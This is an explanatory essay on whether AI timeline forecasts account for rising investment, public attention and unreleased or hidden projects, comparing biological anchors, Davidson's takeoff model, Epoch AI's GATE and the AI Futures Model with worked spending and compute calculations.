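# Whether AI timeline forecasts account for rising investment, public attention and secret projects

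## What is an AI timeline forecast, and where do money, attention and secrecy enter it?

An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated AI capability first exists. Often the capability is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy began using the term in 2016, and Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, concedes that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), note that AI already makes widespread surveillance possible for anyone with enough money, but that this still falls far short of transformative AI.

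Forecasters usually predict something narrower than the transformation of society, because nobody could name the day that happened. Some ask when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others ask about a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly an AI that writes code and chooses and interprets experiments at least as well as the best human researchers, and does so faster and more cheaply. The wording can move the answer by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year difference may be the delay between building the technology, which is strictly speaking what a timeline forecast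 predicts, and putting it to use. American factories, for instance, took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors.

### The median and the most likely year

People often quote a forecast as a single year and confuse the median with the modal year. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the capability a 50% chance of having arrived. The modal year is the year in which arrival is most likely. The two coincide on a symmetrical curve, but timeline curves rise steeply and then trail off over decades, which makes the median later than the modal year.

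In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thought 2028 was the most likely year for such AI to arrive, but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

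When Kokotajlo's group revised its forecasts, several newspapers compared the old modal year with a new median-type figure, which made the delay look longer than it was. Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* offers a sensible remedy, quoting two points on the probability curve. For example, surveyed experts give a 20% chance that full automation of work becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance that it does by 2103.

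Money partly explains the long tail. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, says that investment and chip production cannot keep growing at their recent pace for many more years unless AI automates a great deal first. Otherwise their growth slows, and AI progress slows as a result. On that view, the yearly chance of arrival is highest while spending is still rising steeply, and falls afterwards.

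### How forecasters work, and where investment comes in

Some forecasters build a model from inputs. They start with money, estimate how many chips it buys (usually counted in H100-equivalents, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip), and convert the chips into training compute, the number of calculations, or FLOP, used to train one model. They then multiply training compute by the gain from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same capability for less computing power. The result is called effective compute. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute the capability in question needs, and the forecast is the date when effective compute reaches that level. Some models also track research compute, which a developer uses for experiments and training rather than for serving customers, because experiments lead to better methods. Investment is an explicit number in these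 models, so a critic can change it. The main weakness is the estimate of the required level. Sarma and colleagues point out that a modest change in one biological estimate can move the forecast of the best-known model of this type by decades. AI Futures Project instead uses measured AI performance on coding tasks to set the requirement for automated coding.

One way to forecast AI timelines is to extend a trend in capabilities until it reaches a level that seems high enough. The calculation doesn't include spending, although spending helped produce every point on the trend line. The evaluation group METR, for example, measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. At a 50% success rate, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Forecasters can do the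 same with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale that covers a wider range of abilities. The method also requires tests hard enough to continue the line. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the group's expanded set of tasks was by then almost too easy for the best models.

The remaining approach is to collect people's judgements through expert surveys, forecasting contests and prediction markets. Each respondent decides how much weight to give investment. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median date for artificial general intelligence moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Because the median pools many forecasts, it is hard to tell how much of that shift was a response to spending and how much to the models themselves.

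Spending can also serve as evidence. Sarma and colleagues treat the more than $300 billion a year that large technology firms were putting into AI infrastructure as an implicit forecast by people with money at stake. But they caution that the biggest spenders often make the boldest predictions, so the two signals are hardly independent, and that a firm may spend because it fears a rival, without believing that transformative AI is close.

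Public attention has no agreed unit, and it indirectly affects when transformative AI arrives. It can attract money and talented people, but it can also lead to backlash, regulation, or support for pacing, which means deliberately delaying the date at which developers build AI of a given capability. A trend line reflects the effects of attention during the years it covers, but not the effects of public attitudes that have yet to form. Ord expects those attitudes to matter more the longer transformative AI takes. He suggests that by 2035, unemployment from AI could be in double figures and the politics of regulation could be quite different.

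### Growth that the trend already contains

Moving a trend forecast earlier because investment is rising usually counts the investment twice, since extending the trend already assumes continued growth in investment. Suppose that computing power for AI grew fourfold a year over the period used to fit a trend. Extending that trend to 2030 assumes fourfold growth every year until then. If spending is now expected to double next year, and each dollar will buy 1.4 times as many calculations as before, computing power will grow 2.8-fold. That is fast growth but still slower than the trend, so the news about spending is a reason to move the forecast later.

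Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put this into equations. They let the time horizon Y depend on effective compute, which is training compute C times an algorithmic multiplier A:

Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which use computing power E, while new ideas may get harder to find as methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

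When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. So both parts of effective compute, C directly and A at one remove, grow in step with computing power. Time horizons and computing power each grew at a roughly constant rate from 2019 to 2025, and if training and experiments keep their shares of the total, it follows that

growth rate of Y = c × growth rate of (E + C)

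where c is a constant. Halve the growth rate of research compute and the growth rate of the time horizon halves as well. Going from ten-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks takes four doublings. That is 28 months at the old seven-month pace and 56 months at half the pace. If computing power grew half as fast again as before, it would take about 19.

As a check, the three researchers took two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share a training method but differ in size. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute along nearly the same straight line in each family, over about four orders of magnitude. After the researchers allowed for each family and benchmark having a different starting level, a single shared slope accounted for 91% of the remaining variation. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and they do not call the result decisive. They then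 based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. This moved the forecast date for AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

The size of these delays depends on the assumption that computing power alone limits algorithmic progress. If research labour also matters, and AI systems begin to supply it in quantity, capability could grow faster without extra spending, and the proportion would no longer hold. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model holds only until such a feedback loop begins.

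The slope of a trend also depends on what developers spent the money on. METR's measurements show faster growth since 2024, but *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Spending on reinforcement learning can grow much faster than the total budget only while it is a small part of it. A forecaster who extends the trend from 2024 rather than 2019 is therefore assuming that the faster pace will last.

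Lifland's group accounts for changes in investment by plotting time horizons against the logarithm of effective compute instead of calendar time. The group forecasts the growth of effective compute separately, so a change in investment changes the forecast date. Sarma and colleagues take the simpler approach of stating in their review that they largely assume investment will continue on its present path. They leave the alternative, another "AI winter", mostly unexplored.

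### Four dates for one capability

Even with the growth question settled, "when" can mean four things: when a model with the capability first exists, when the developer's staff use it, when the developer announces it, and when the public can use it. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, shows how far apart these dates can be. According to the system card that Anthropic published in April 2026, the company held a 24-hour internal safety review and gave its staff an early version on 24 February. The capability must have existed somewhat earlier. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a data leak exposed the model in March and that Anthropic announced it in April but gave access only to selected partners. It also reports that the public got Fable 5, the first model of that class on general release, on 9 June, fifteen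 weeks after staff got the early version of Mythos Preview. Even then, Fable 5 came with safeguards that pass certain high-risk requests to a weaker model.

The sequence can also stop partway. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman lists Google's Imagen and DeepMind's Gopher as systems that their developers had announced but kept closed. A company may also use a model only internally for its whole life, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out, in which case there is no fourth date.

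In a hypothetical case, a company finishes training a model on 1 March 2029 that can complete a month-long software project on its own. Staff start using it in April, the company announces it in July, and customers get it in October. An engineer and a civil servant both foresaw all of this, but when a journalist asked them when such a system would arrive, the engineer said March 2029 and the civil servant said October 2029. Their answers differ by seven months only because the engineer dated the end of training and the civil servant dated the release to customers. A reader who moves the engineer's date earlier because companies are always ahead of what they release would be subtracting the same seven months twice.

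The regular measurements in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cover public models, so a trend line through them predicts when the public will have a capability. The capability exists earlier, by the length of the internal-public gap, which is the time (or the amount of capability) by which a company's best internal model leads the best model the public can use. If the gap stays constant, the line's dates are too late for internal models but its slope is still right. If the gap widens, the slope is wrong too. For example, if the gap grew from three months to nine over two years, public models would show only eighteen months of internal progress in that time.

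### Unreleased systems and hidden projects

The internal-public gap concerns publicly known companies. Outsiders can follow much of their hiring, building and fundraising even when they cannot see the newest model. The known frontier consists of the best systems these developers hold, released or not. It includes even the extreme case Solaiman describes, a fully trained system known only to a select group inside the developer, because the developer itself is publicly known.

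Outsiders have limited information about these systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that release produces signals anyone can observe, while internal use does not, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) says it is unclear whether internal systems go through the same testing as released ones. The gap between internal and released systems may also grow where it matters most, in models capable of AI research. Interviewers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked AI researchers what companies would do with such models. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the point, half expected companies to keep them internal and only 20% expected public release. One described a company that trains a large model, never sells it, and uses it to train the cheaper models it sells. The sample is small, and interviewees also named pressures against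 secrecy, such as the need for revenue and leaks by insiders. Lifland thinks a close race between companies would make a small gap more likely.

A hidden project is a frontier AI programme that the public does not know exists. Its money, chips and researchers may be missing from the totals that input models start with, and its systems do not appear on any trend line. Sarma and colleagues state that their review uses no classified assessments or proprietary information from AI laboratories, so it could not directly include such a programme. The obvious candidate is a national project, a government-led programme that pools a country's AI resources, but national projects need not be secret, and one that a government announces becomes part of the known frontier. A hidden project makes the first transformative AI arrive earlier only if it builds it before the known companies do.

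## How do forecasting models represent rising investment?

Every forecast built from inputs includes an estimate of how much developers will spend, and the main models produce that estimate differently. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report (2020) sets a spending path in advance. In Tom Davidson's model (2023), spending rises faster once AI can do enough useful work. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulated investor decides how much to spend. The newest of the four is the AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo and Lifland's group introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) and has since revised. It also sets the spending path in advance, and most of its detail concerns how AI speeds up research.

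### The arithmetic of spending

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson splits training compute into what a dollar buys and how many dollars developers spend, so that the effective compute of the largest training run has three factors:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Doubling any one of these doubles the result, so a forecaster can trade money against better chips or better methods. Suppose that some capability needs a thousand times the effective compute of today's largest training run. Chips deliver 1.3 times as many calculations per dollar each year, and algorithms improve threefold a year, a little slower than the 3.5 times that Whitfill and colleagues estimate. If spending stays flat, effective compute grows 1.3 × 3 = 3.9 times a year, and the wait is

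ln(1000) / ln(3.9) ≈ 5.1 years

If spending doubles every year, effective compute grows 7.8 times a year and the wait falls to 3.4 years. Other spending paths give other waits:

| Spending on the largest training run | Years until the thousandfold rise | Spending by then, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 5.1 | the same |
| Doubles every year | 3.4 | 10 times |
| Triples every year | 2.8 | 22 times |
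| Flat for two years, then triples every year | 3.7 | 6.5 times |
| Doubles for two years, then flat | 4.1 | 4 times |

If spending doubles every year instead of staying flat, the wait shortens by about 20 months. Tripling instead of doubling shortens it by less than seven more months, and the final training run costs twice as much. Better chips and algorithms provide much of the needed progress anyway, so each further increase in spending growth shortens the wait by less.

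How much effective compute a capability requires can matter more than spending. If it requires 100,000 times today's effective compute, the wait is 8.5 years with flat spending and 5.6 years if spending doubles every year. In the doubling case, a 100-fold error in the requirement moves the date by more than two years.

The example makes an important oversimplification by holding algorithmic progress at threefold a year regardless of the budget, even though some of the money pays for the experiments that produce better algorithms.

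### Biological anchors: a spending path set in advance

Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wanted to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. In an AXRP (2021) interview, she made "transformative" measurable by defining it as making the economy grow ten times as fast. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, using four reference points from biology: the computation done over all of evolution, the computation done in one human lifetime, the computing power of the brain, and the amount of information in the genome. All four depend on an estimate of how many calculations the brain performs per second.

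The other half of the model estimates what developers can afford. Cotra projected the price of computation, the pace of algorithmic progress and the willingness to spend, and combined them to estimate the largest training run that somebody would pay for in each year. The model then calculates the probability that this run is big enough. According to Hadshar, who compared the model with the results of a forecasting tournament, Cotra's best-guess settings gave about a 46% chance by 2050, and her own median was 2050.

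Willingness to spend starts at the cost of the most expensive training run in 2025 and grows from there at a rate set by a doubling time. According to Davidson, once spending on the largest run reaches about $200 billion, it grows at only 3% a year. That is roughly the normal growth rate of the world economy, so spending then stays at a nearly constant share of GDP, which is 0.2% for a world economy of about $100 trillion.

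Effective compute grows more slowly once spending reaches the ceiling. Cotra expected the price-performance of chips and the efficiency of algorithms each to double about every two and a half years. With spending growing at 3% a year, effective compute then grows by a factor of about 1.8 a year, and a further thousandfold rise takes nearly twelve years. Nothing that happens in the model can raise the ceiling, so even an AI system that earned its owner a trillion dollars a year would not change the training budget.

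Hadshar's comparison gives a rough idea of how much these economic inputs matter. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, including 80 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. Hadshar put the superforecasters' median expectations for chip prices, training budgets and algorithmic efficiency into Cotra's model and left the biological requirement unchanged. The probability fell to 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The comparison can't isolate the effect of spending because all three inputs changed together, but it shows that two groups could accept the same theory of what AI requires and still reach forecasts decades apart because they disagreed about costs and budgets.

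Cotra also partly allowed for unreleased systems. She guessed in 2020 that the largest training run for an unreleased or proprietary model was already two to eight times as big as that of AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft, and had cost between $2 million and $8 million. She specified that her spending forecasts were for the date when a developer completes a run, which may be well before anyone publishes it. If effective compute grows 3.9 times a year, a lead of two to eight times amounts to between six and eighteen months.

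In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast earlier, to 2040. ChatGPT was released three months later, so the investment boom that followed it did not influence the change.

### Davidson's model: spending that jumps when AI proves useful

Davidson kept Cotra's basic approach but changed how it models investment. He thought that AI well short of human level could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output, while investment in AI software and hardware was still in the tens of billions. He reasoned that companies and governments would eventually notice this gap, a moment he calls "wake-up". His best guess is that wake-up comes when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that adopting the AI would be profitable and that an organisation could make the necessary changes within a year.

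After wake-up, spending on the largest training run at first roughly triples every year, because developers can devote a rising share of the world's AI chips to a single run. Once that share reaches its limit, spending can grow only as fast as total spending on AI chips, which Davidson expects to double about every three years. He based this figure on the growth of semiconductor revenue, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and how quickly countries expanded munitions production in wartime. Wake-up also raises annual growth in hardware research inputs from about 4% to 17%, and in the software research workforce from about 20% to 25%. Spending on the largest training run can eventually reach about 1% of world GDP, though in most simulations AI automates all cognitive tasks before then.

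There is also a feedback loop in which AI automates tasks, the economy grows faster, and a fixed share of a larger economy buys more chips. If GDP growth rises from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest training run grows four percentage points faster. AI also takes over part of the research on chips and algorithms.

Davidson's model gives a median date of 2043 for AI that can perform virtually all cognitive tasks, ten years earlier than the 2053 he gets from biological anchors with the same distribution of training requirements. He attributes about six of those years to AI systems that speed up research and economic growth before full automation, and only about two to faster growth in the share of world GDP spent on a training run. Lowering the median training requirement from 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP had a larger effect, moving the median date from 2043 to 2034.

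The dates in Davidson's report are now mainly of historical interest. Its original settings had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year at the start, but by 2025 the measured rate was closer to twelvefold. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when it uses newer data on computing power and algorithms.

The idea of a wake-up has held up better than the dates, but the trigger looks wrong. Davidson estimates that workers receive about half of a world GDP of $100 trillion, so automating 6% of their tasks would be worth around $3 trillion a year. In late 2025 the leading AI companies had a combined revenue of about $20 billion a year, less than a hundredth of that, while large technology firms were spending about fifteen times that revenue on AI infrastructure. The comparison is rough because revenue lags behind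 what a technology could do, but investors seem to have acted on what they expected AI to become, well before it had proved its worth on anything like the scale Davidson had in mind.

In his Open Philanthropy report, Davidson mentions two things that could set off a surge in investment: AI companies reinvesting their revenue and impressive demonstrations attracting outside money. He models neither in detail. Among the model's limitations, he lists that it leaves out the incentives to invest and relies on "hacky assumptions" about how investment changes at wake-up, the point when investment starts growing faster.

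### GATE: spending chosen inside the model

The Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) treats investment as a decision. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes an imaginary "social planner" who runs the world economy and tries to maximize the value of an average household's consumption over time. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, chips, hardware and software research, and ordinary capital such as factories. More effective compute lets AI automate more tasks, automation raises output, and the planner invests some of the extra output in more AI. The planner anticipates these gains and will give up some consumption now to get them sooner.

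Rapid expansion is expensive. Epoch AI includes an adjustment cost, so that the price of additional computing power rises with the speed at which the planner tries to install it. The user can set how steep the cost is. If it rises with the square of investment, on a timescale of one year, the formula reduces to

total cost = cost at normal prices × (1 + g/2)

where g is the new computing power installed in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. Doubling the stock in a year (g = 1) costs one and a half times the normal price. Adding ten times the existing stock costs six times the normal price.

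Even with such costs, the best level of AI investment for the model's planner in 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux*. By comparison, OpenAI and its partners committed $500 billion over several years to Stargate, the data-centre project they announced in 2025. The planner invests so much because the world pays its workers about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that value. Reaching full automation even slightly earlier is therefore worth trillions.

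Potlogea and Ho tried to find out why real investors spend so much less. One possible reason is that a company can't capture all the benefits of its research, because competitors and customers share them. Adding this to the model barely changed first-year investment. They then added uncertainty by having the planner believe there was a 50% chance that AI would eventually automate everything and a 50% chance that it would get stuck at 30% of tasks. With both changes, first-year investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above anything observed. They suggest other possible reasons, including fear of future regulation or taxes, the cost of robots for physical work, and conformism, but say they don't know which is the main one.

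The planner's expectations can change suddenly, because all the paths of automation it considers are identical until one of them levels off. In Potlogea and Ho's case, the planner therefore learns nothing about which path is the true one while AI automates the first 30% of tasks. As soon as AI goes beyond 30%, the planner rules out the pessimistic path, and its confidence in full automation jumps from 50% to 100%. Real investors learn more gradually, from benchmark results, sales and one another. But this mechanism provides a reason for investment to change when it does, which Davidson's model lacks.

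The planner also has no competitors. As *GATE* acknowledges, the model leaves out market power and strategic behaviour, so it can't show how competition affects investment or a company's decision to hold back a capability. A company may spend more than its expected profits justify if it fears losing the whole market to a rival, or less if it has a comfortable lead. Adding competition to GATE could therefore raise or lower the modelled investment, and might widen the gap between the model and reality.

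In its announcement of GATE, Epoch AI reported that even under conservative assumptions the world could gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that the model's median parameters lead to full automation in 2034. But in the model, the world began spending a large part of its income on AI in 2025, which did not happen. If everything else in GATE were right, lower actual spending would be a reason to expect full automation later than 2034. Its other estimates could be wrong in the opposite direction, for instance if AI needs less computation than the model requires.

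Epoch AI says that GATE's results depend on the model's assumptions and aren't the organisation's own forecasts. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* nevertheless uses GATE and Davidson's model as a benchmark for its most extreme scenario, in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030.

### The AI Futures Model: detailed research, simple money

The AI Futures Model represents a single leading AI company rather than the world economy. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is much narrower than Cotra's or Davidson's, so forecasts for it should be earlier even if forecasters agree about the pace of progress.

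The modellers set the company's computing power and human workforce in advance, with a value of each for every date. Some of the computing power goes into experiments and some into training. Human engineers and AI systems together write the code for the experiments, and better "research taste", meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, makes each experiment more valuable. The experiments improve the algorithms, with diminishing returns. The resulting effective compute determines how capable the next AI systems are and how much of the research they can do.

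The original version estimates the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs by extrapolating METR's time horizons to the task length that the modellers think corresponds to fully automated coding. Cotra, Davidson and the GATE team had all relied on comparisons with the human brain for this estimate.

The group expects growth in its model's inputs to slow for lack of chips, investment, recruits or energy. The December 2025 version projected slower growth in computing power and staff than the model behind *AI 2027* did, which accounts for about one year of a roughly five-year delay in the forecast date for automated coding. Including the computing power that experiments need added another year, and new estimates of various parameters added one more. The remaining two years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could automate coding completely.

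Money therefore has a limited role in the model. Higher revenue does not lead a company to buy more chips, and investors never respond to AI progress by suddenly spending more. A user who expects a spending boom has to add it to the computing series by hand. The model also leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Lifland thinks these would matter mainly after AI has automated coding, because they take longer to have an effect than software improvements do.

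In 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again, for reasons that had little to do with investment. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, and both forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. The update used revenue only as supporting evidence, reporting that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

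By August, the model formally included revenue. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that they had become unhappy with relying on time horizons alone. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially, which can change the forecast date by years. The group therefore added two more ways to estimate the effective compute required, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of a company's software engineers.

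Revenue serves here as a measure of how capable AI has become, though an economist might have expected it to pay for chips. A simple calculation from the previous December illustrates the approach. Revenue at the leading AI companies was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. No industry has ever grown that fast for so long, and the result depends heavily on the growth rate. If revenue only doubled each year, it would reach $100 trillion in early 2038.

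Using revenue this way again risks double counting. If revenue doubles because companies have just bought a lot of computing power, and the forecast already includes that purchase, only part of the increase is new information.

The three methods gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which the group found mildly reassuring. Each forecaster then weighted the methods and made further adjustments. As of August 2026, their median dates were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. These forecasts assume companies will move as fast as is technically feasible, so a reader who expects regulation or deliberate pacing to slow development would expect later dates.

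### Do the models only restate their authors' beliefs?

A model with many adjustable parameters can produce almost any date, so readers may suspect that its authors chose the parameters to match what they already believed. The most thorough test of this suspicion came in June 2025, when a computational physicist worked through the code of the timeline model published with *AI 2027*.

Much of the critique concerned one curve. In about 40% of the simulations, the time horizon grew faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling took 4.5 months, the next 4.05, the next about 3.6, and so on. The times add up to

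4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. One reader of the critique reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the median date for superhuman coding was still as early as 2035. The modellers had given little justification for the 10% figure and no uncertainty range.

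The group accepted some of this and fixed an error in how the code estimated AI's contribution to research, which made the median about nine months later. That fix, corrections prompted by a second critic and a few of the group's own moved the median in that version from August 2027 to November 2029. But the group defended the shape of the curve. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, so if such an AI is possible, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. The group also argued that people have to make decisions about the future anyway, and that intuition combined with an explicit model is better than intuition alone.

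Their argument about the curve shows that the trend must bend upwards before AI surpasses people at everything. It doesn't show that the bend has begun or how sharp it will be, which determine the date. In December 2025 Kokotajlo calculated that replacing the faster curve with an ordinary exponential would delay the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Slower growth in computing power and staff had delayed it by about one year. The choice of curve, on which there is little evidence, therefore affects the forecast more than the group's whole revision of its expectations about resources did.

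Coding uplift avoids some of that problem, but estimates of its present value vary widely. The simplest model assumes that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimates that AI already makes engineers twice as fast, that the excess doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. METR measured a present speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, but thought these figures too low because developers who found AI most useful were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff, in an internal survey, put it at around 4 times. The wait would be 33 months from a starting value of 1.2 and 13 months from 4. A forecaster has to choose a value in between, and a prior belief about timelines could easily influence the choice.

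There is also evidence that models can change their authors' minds. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that the model's result conflicted with his intuition that automated coding was less than five years away, and that he had mostly gone with the model. Lifland instead moved his median more than a year later than the model's result, to allow for mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

GATE's results were even more surprising. Potlogea and Ho had expected rapid growth, but the default settings gave 23% a year for 2027, which they considered extremely unlikely. They and their colleagues then added features that restrain investment and automation. Potlogea and Ho recognise that the more restraints a modeller adds to make the results believable, the more the results reflect what the modeller already found believable. For this reason, the restraints are optional, and the default version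 still gives figures that nobody at Epoch AI would defend as a prediction.

The objection weakens the model's dates more than its estimate of how investment changes them. Davidson's trigger and growth rates are guesses, but they are written down, so anyone can replace them and run the model again. If two runs differ only in how much developers spend, they share many of the same doubtful assumptions, so the difference between their dates is easier to trust than either date. That difference still depends on how far away the capability is and how much more research the extra money can buy.

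## How much sooner does extra money bring transformative AI?

If a developer's computing power is already quadrupling every year, making it permanently ten times larger brings a given capability forward by about 1.7 years, and doubling it does so by six months. These figures follow from Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which progress depends on computing power, and they assume that AI systems contribute little to AI research. If AI could at some point keep research accelerating without more chips or staff, extra money might matter more before that point and less after it.

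### Why each improvement costs more than the last

Dividing the model's equation for algorithmic progress by A, the quality of the algorithms, gives their growth rate:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ / A^β

Here E is the computing power a company spends on experiments, and k is a constant.

The exponent λ determines how much additional experiments speed up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of experiments doubles progress. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many experiments to double its progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the same equation with research effort in place of computing power, and attributes the diminishing returns to researchers duplicating one another's work when they work in parallel.

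The exponent β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is positive, better algorithms make the next 1% improvement harder. Tadepalli mentions two easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

Economists see this pattern in many industries. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chip density kept growing exponentially only because research effort grew so much. Clancy reviews their evidence alongside other studies in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* and finds it striking that the required effort rises so consistently across very different fields.

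For AI, the ratio λ/β matters more than either exponent alone. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI. At that ratio, a company whose algorithms have become twice as good needs about 2.1 times as much computing power for experiments if it is to keep improving them at the same percentage rate. That is a steep requirement, but a company whose computing power quadruples every year can meet it.

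The same ratio determines the long-run pace of algorithmic progress. If A grows more than λ/β times as fast as E, the fraction's denominator grows faster than its numerator and progress slows. If A grows more slowly than that, progress speeds up. At recent growth rates, half of the adjustment to the long-run pace takes only months.

The last step goes from effective compute to time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that 10% more effective compute lengthens the time horizon by about 4.4%, an exponent of 0.454. Putting the pieces together gives

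growth rate of Y = 0.454 × (growth rate of C + 0.95 × growth rate of E)

where Y is the time horizon and C is training compute. If C and E grow at the same rate, the time horizon grows 0.454 × 1.95 = 0.89 times as fast as computing power. The historical record roughly agrees: OpenAI's research compute and the time horizons of its models grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025.

### A one-off increase and faster growth

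Growth rates in this model are logarithmic, so if a company's computing power quadruples every year, halving its growth rate means its computing power doubles every year instead. Time horizons that used to double every seven months then double every fourteen months.

A one-off increase works differently. Suppose that an investor makes the company's computing power ten times larger from today, and that it then goes on quadrupling every year as before. The time saved is

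ln(10) / ln(4) ≈ 1.66 years

because on every future date the company has the computing power that it would otherwise have had 1.66 years later. The full benefit takes time to arrive. Larger training runs alone are worth about ten months, and the rest comes as the additional experiments produce better algorithms. After that the company stays 1.66 years ahead of its old path and gets no further ahead.

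Faster growth, by contrast, saves more time the further away the capability is. The table compares several changes for a company whose computing power would otherwise quadruple every year. It leaves out the time algorithms need to catch up, so the dates after a one-off increase are slightly too early.

| Change in computing power | Wait for a capability otherwise 3 years away | Wait for a capability otherwise 10 years away |
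|---|---|---|
| Doubles at once, then grows as before | 2.5 years | 9.5 years |
| Rises tenfold at once, then grows as before | 1.3 years | 8.3 years |
| Grows sixfold a year from now on | 2.3 years | 7.7 years |
| Grows only twofold a year from now on | 6 years | 20 years |

The tenfold increase saves more time than a rise to sixfold annual growth for a capability three years away, but less for one ten years away. Both save the same amount of time for a capability a little over seven years away, because after nearly six years of sixfold growth the company has ten times the computing power it would have had anyway.

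A one-off increase also saves more time when underlying growth is slow. If computing power only doubles every year, a tenfold increase saves 3.3 years. A forecaster who expects chip purchases to level off should therefore expect something like a sudden government programme to bring the date forward by more than it would during a boom.

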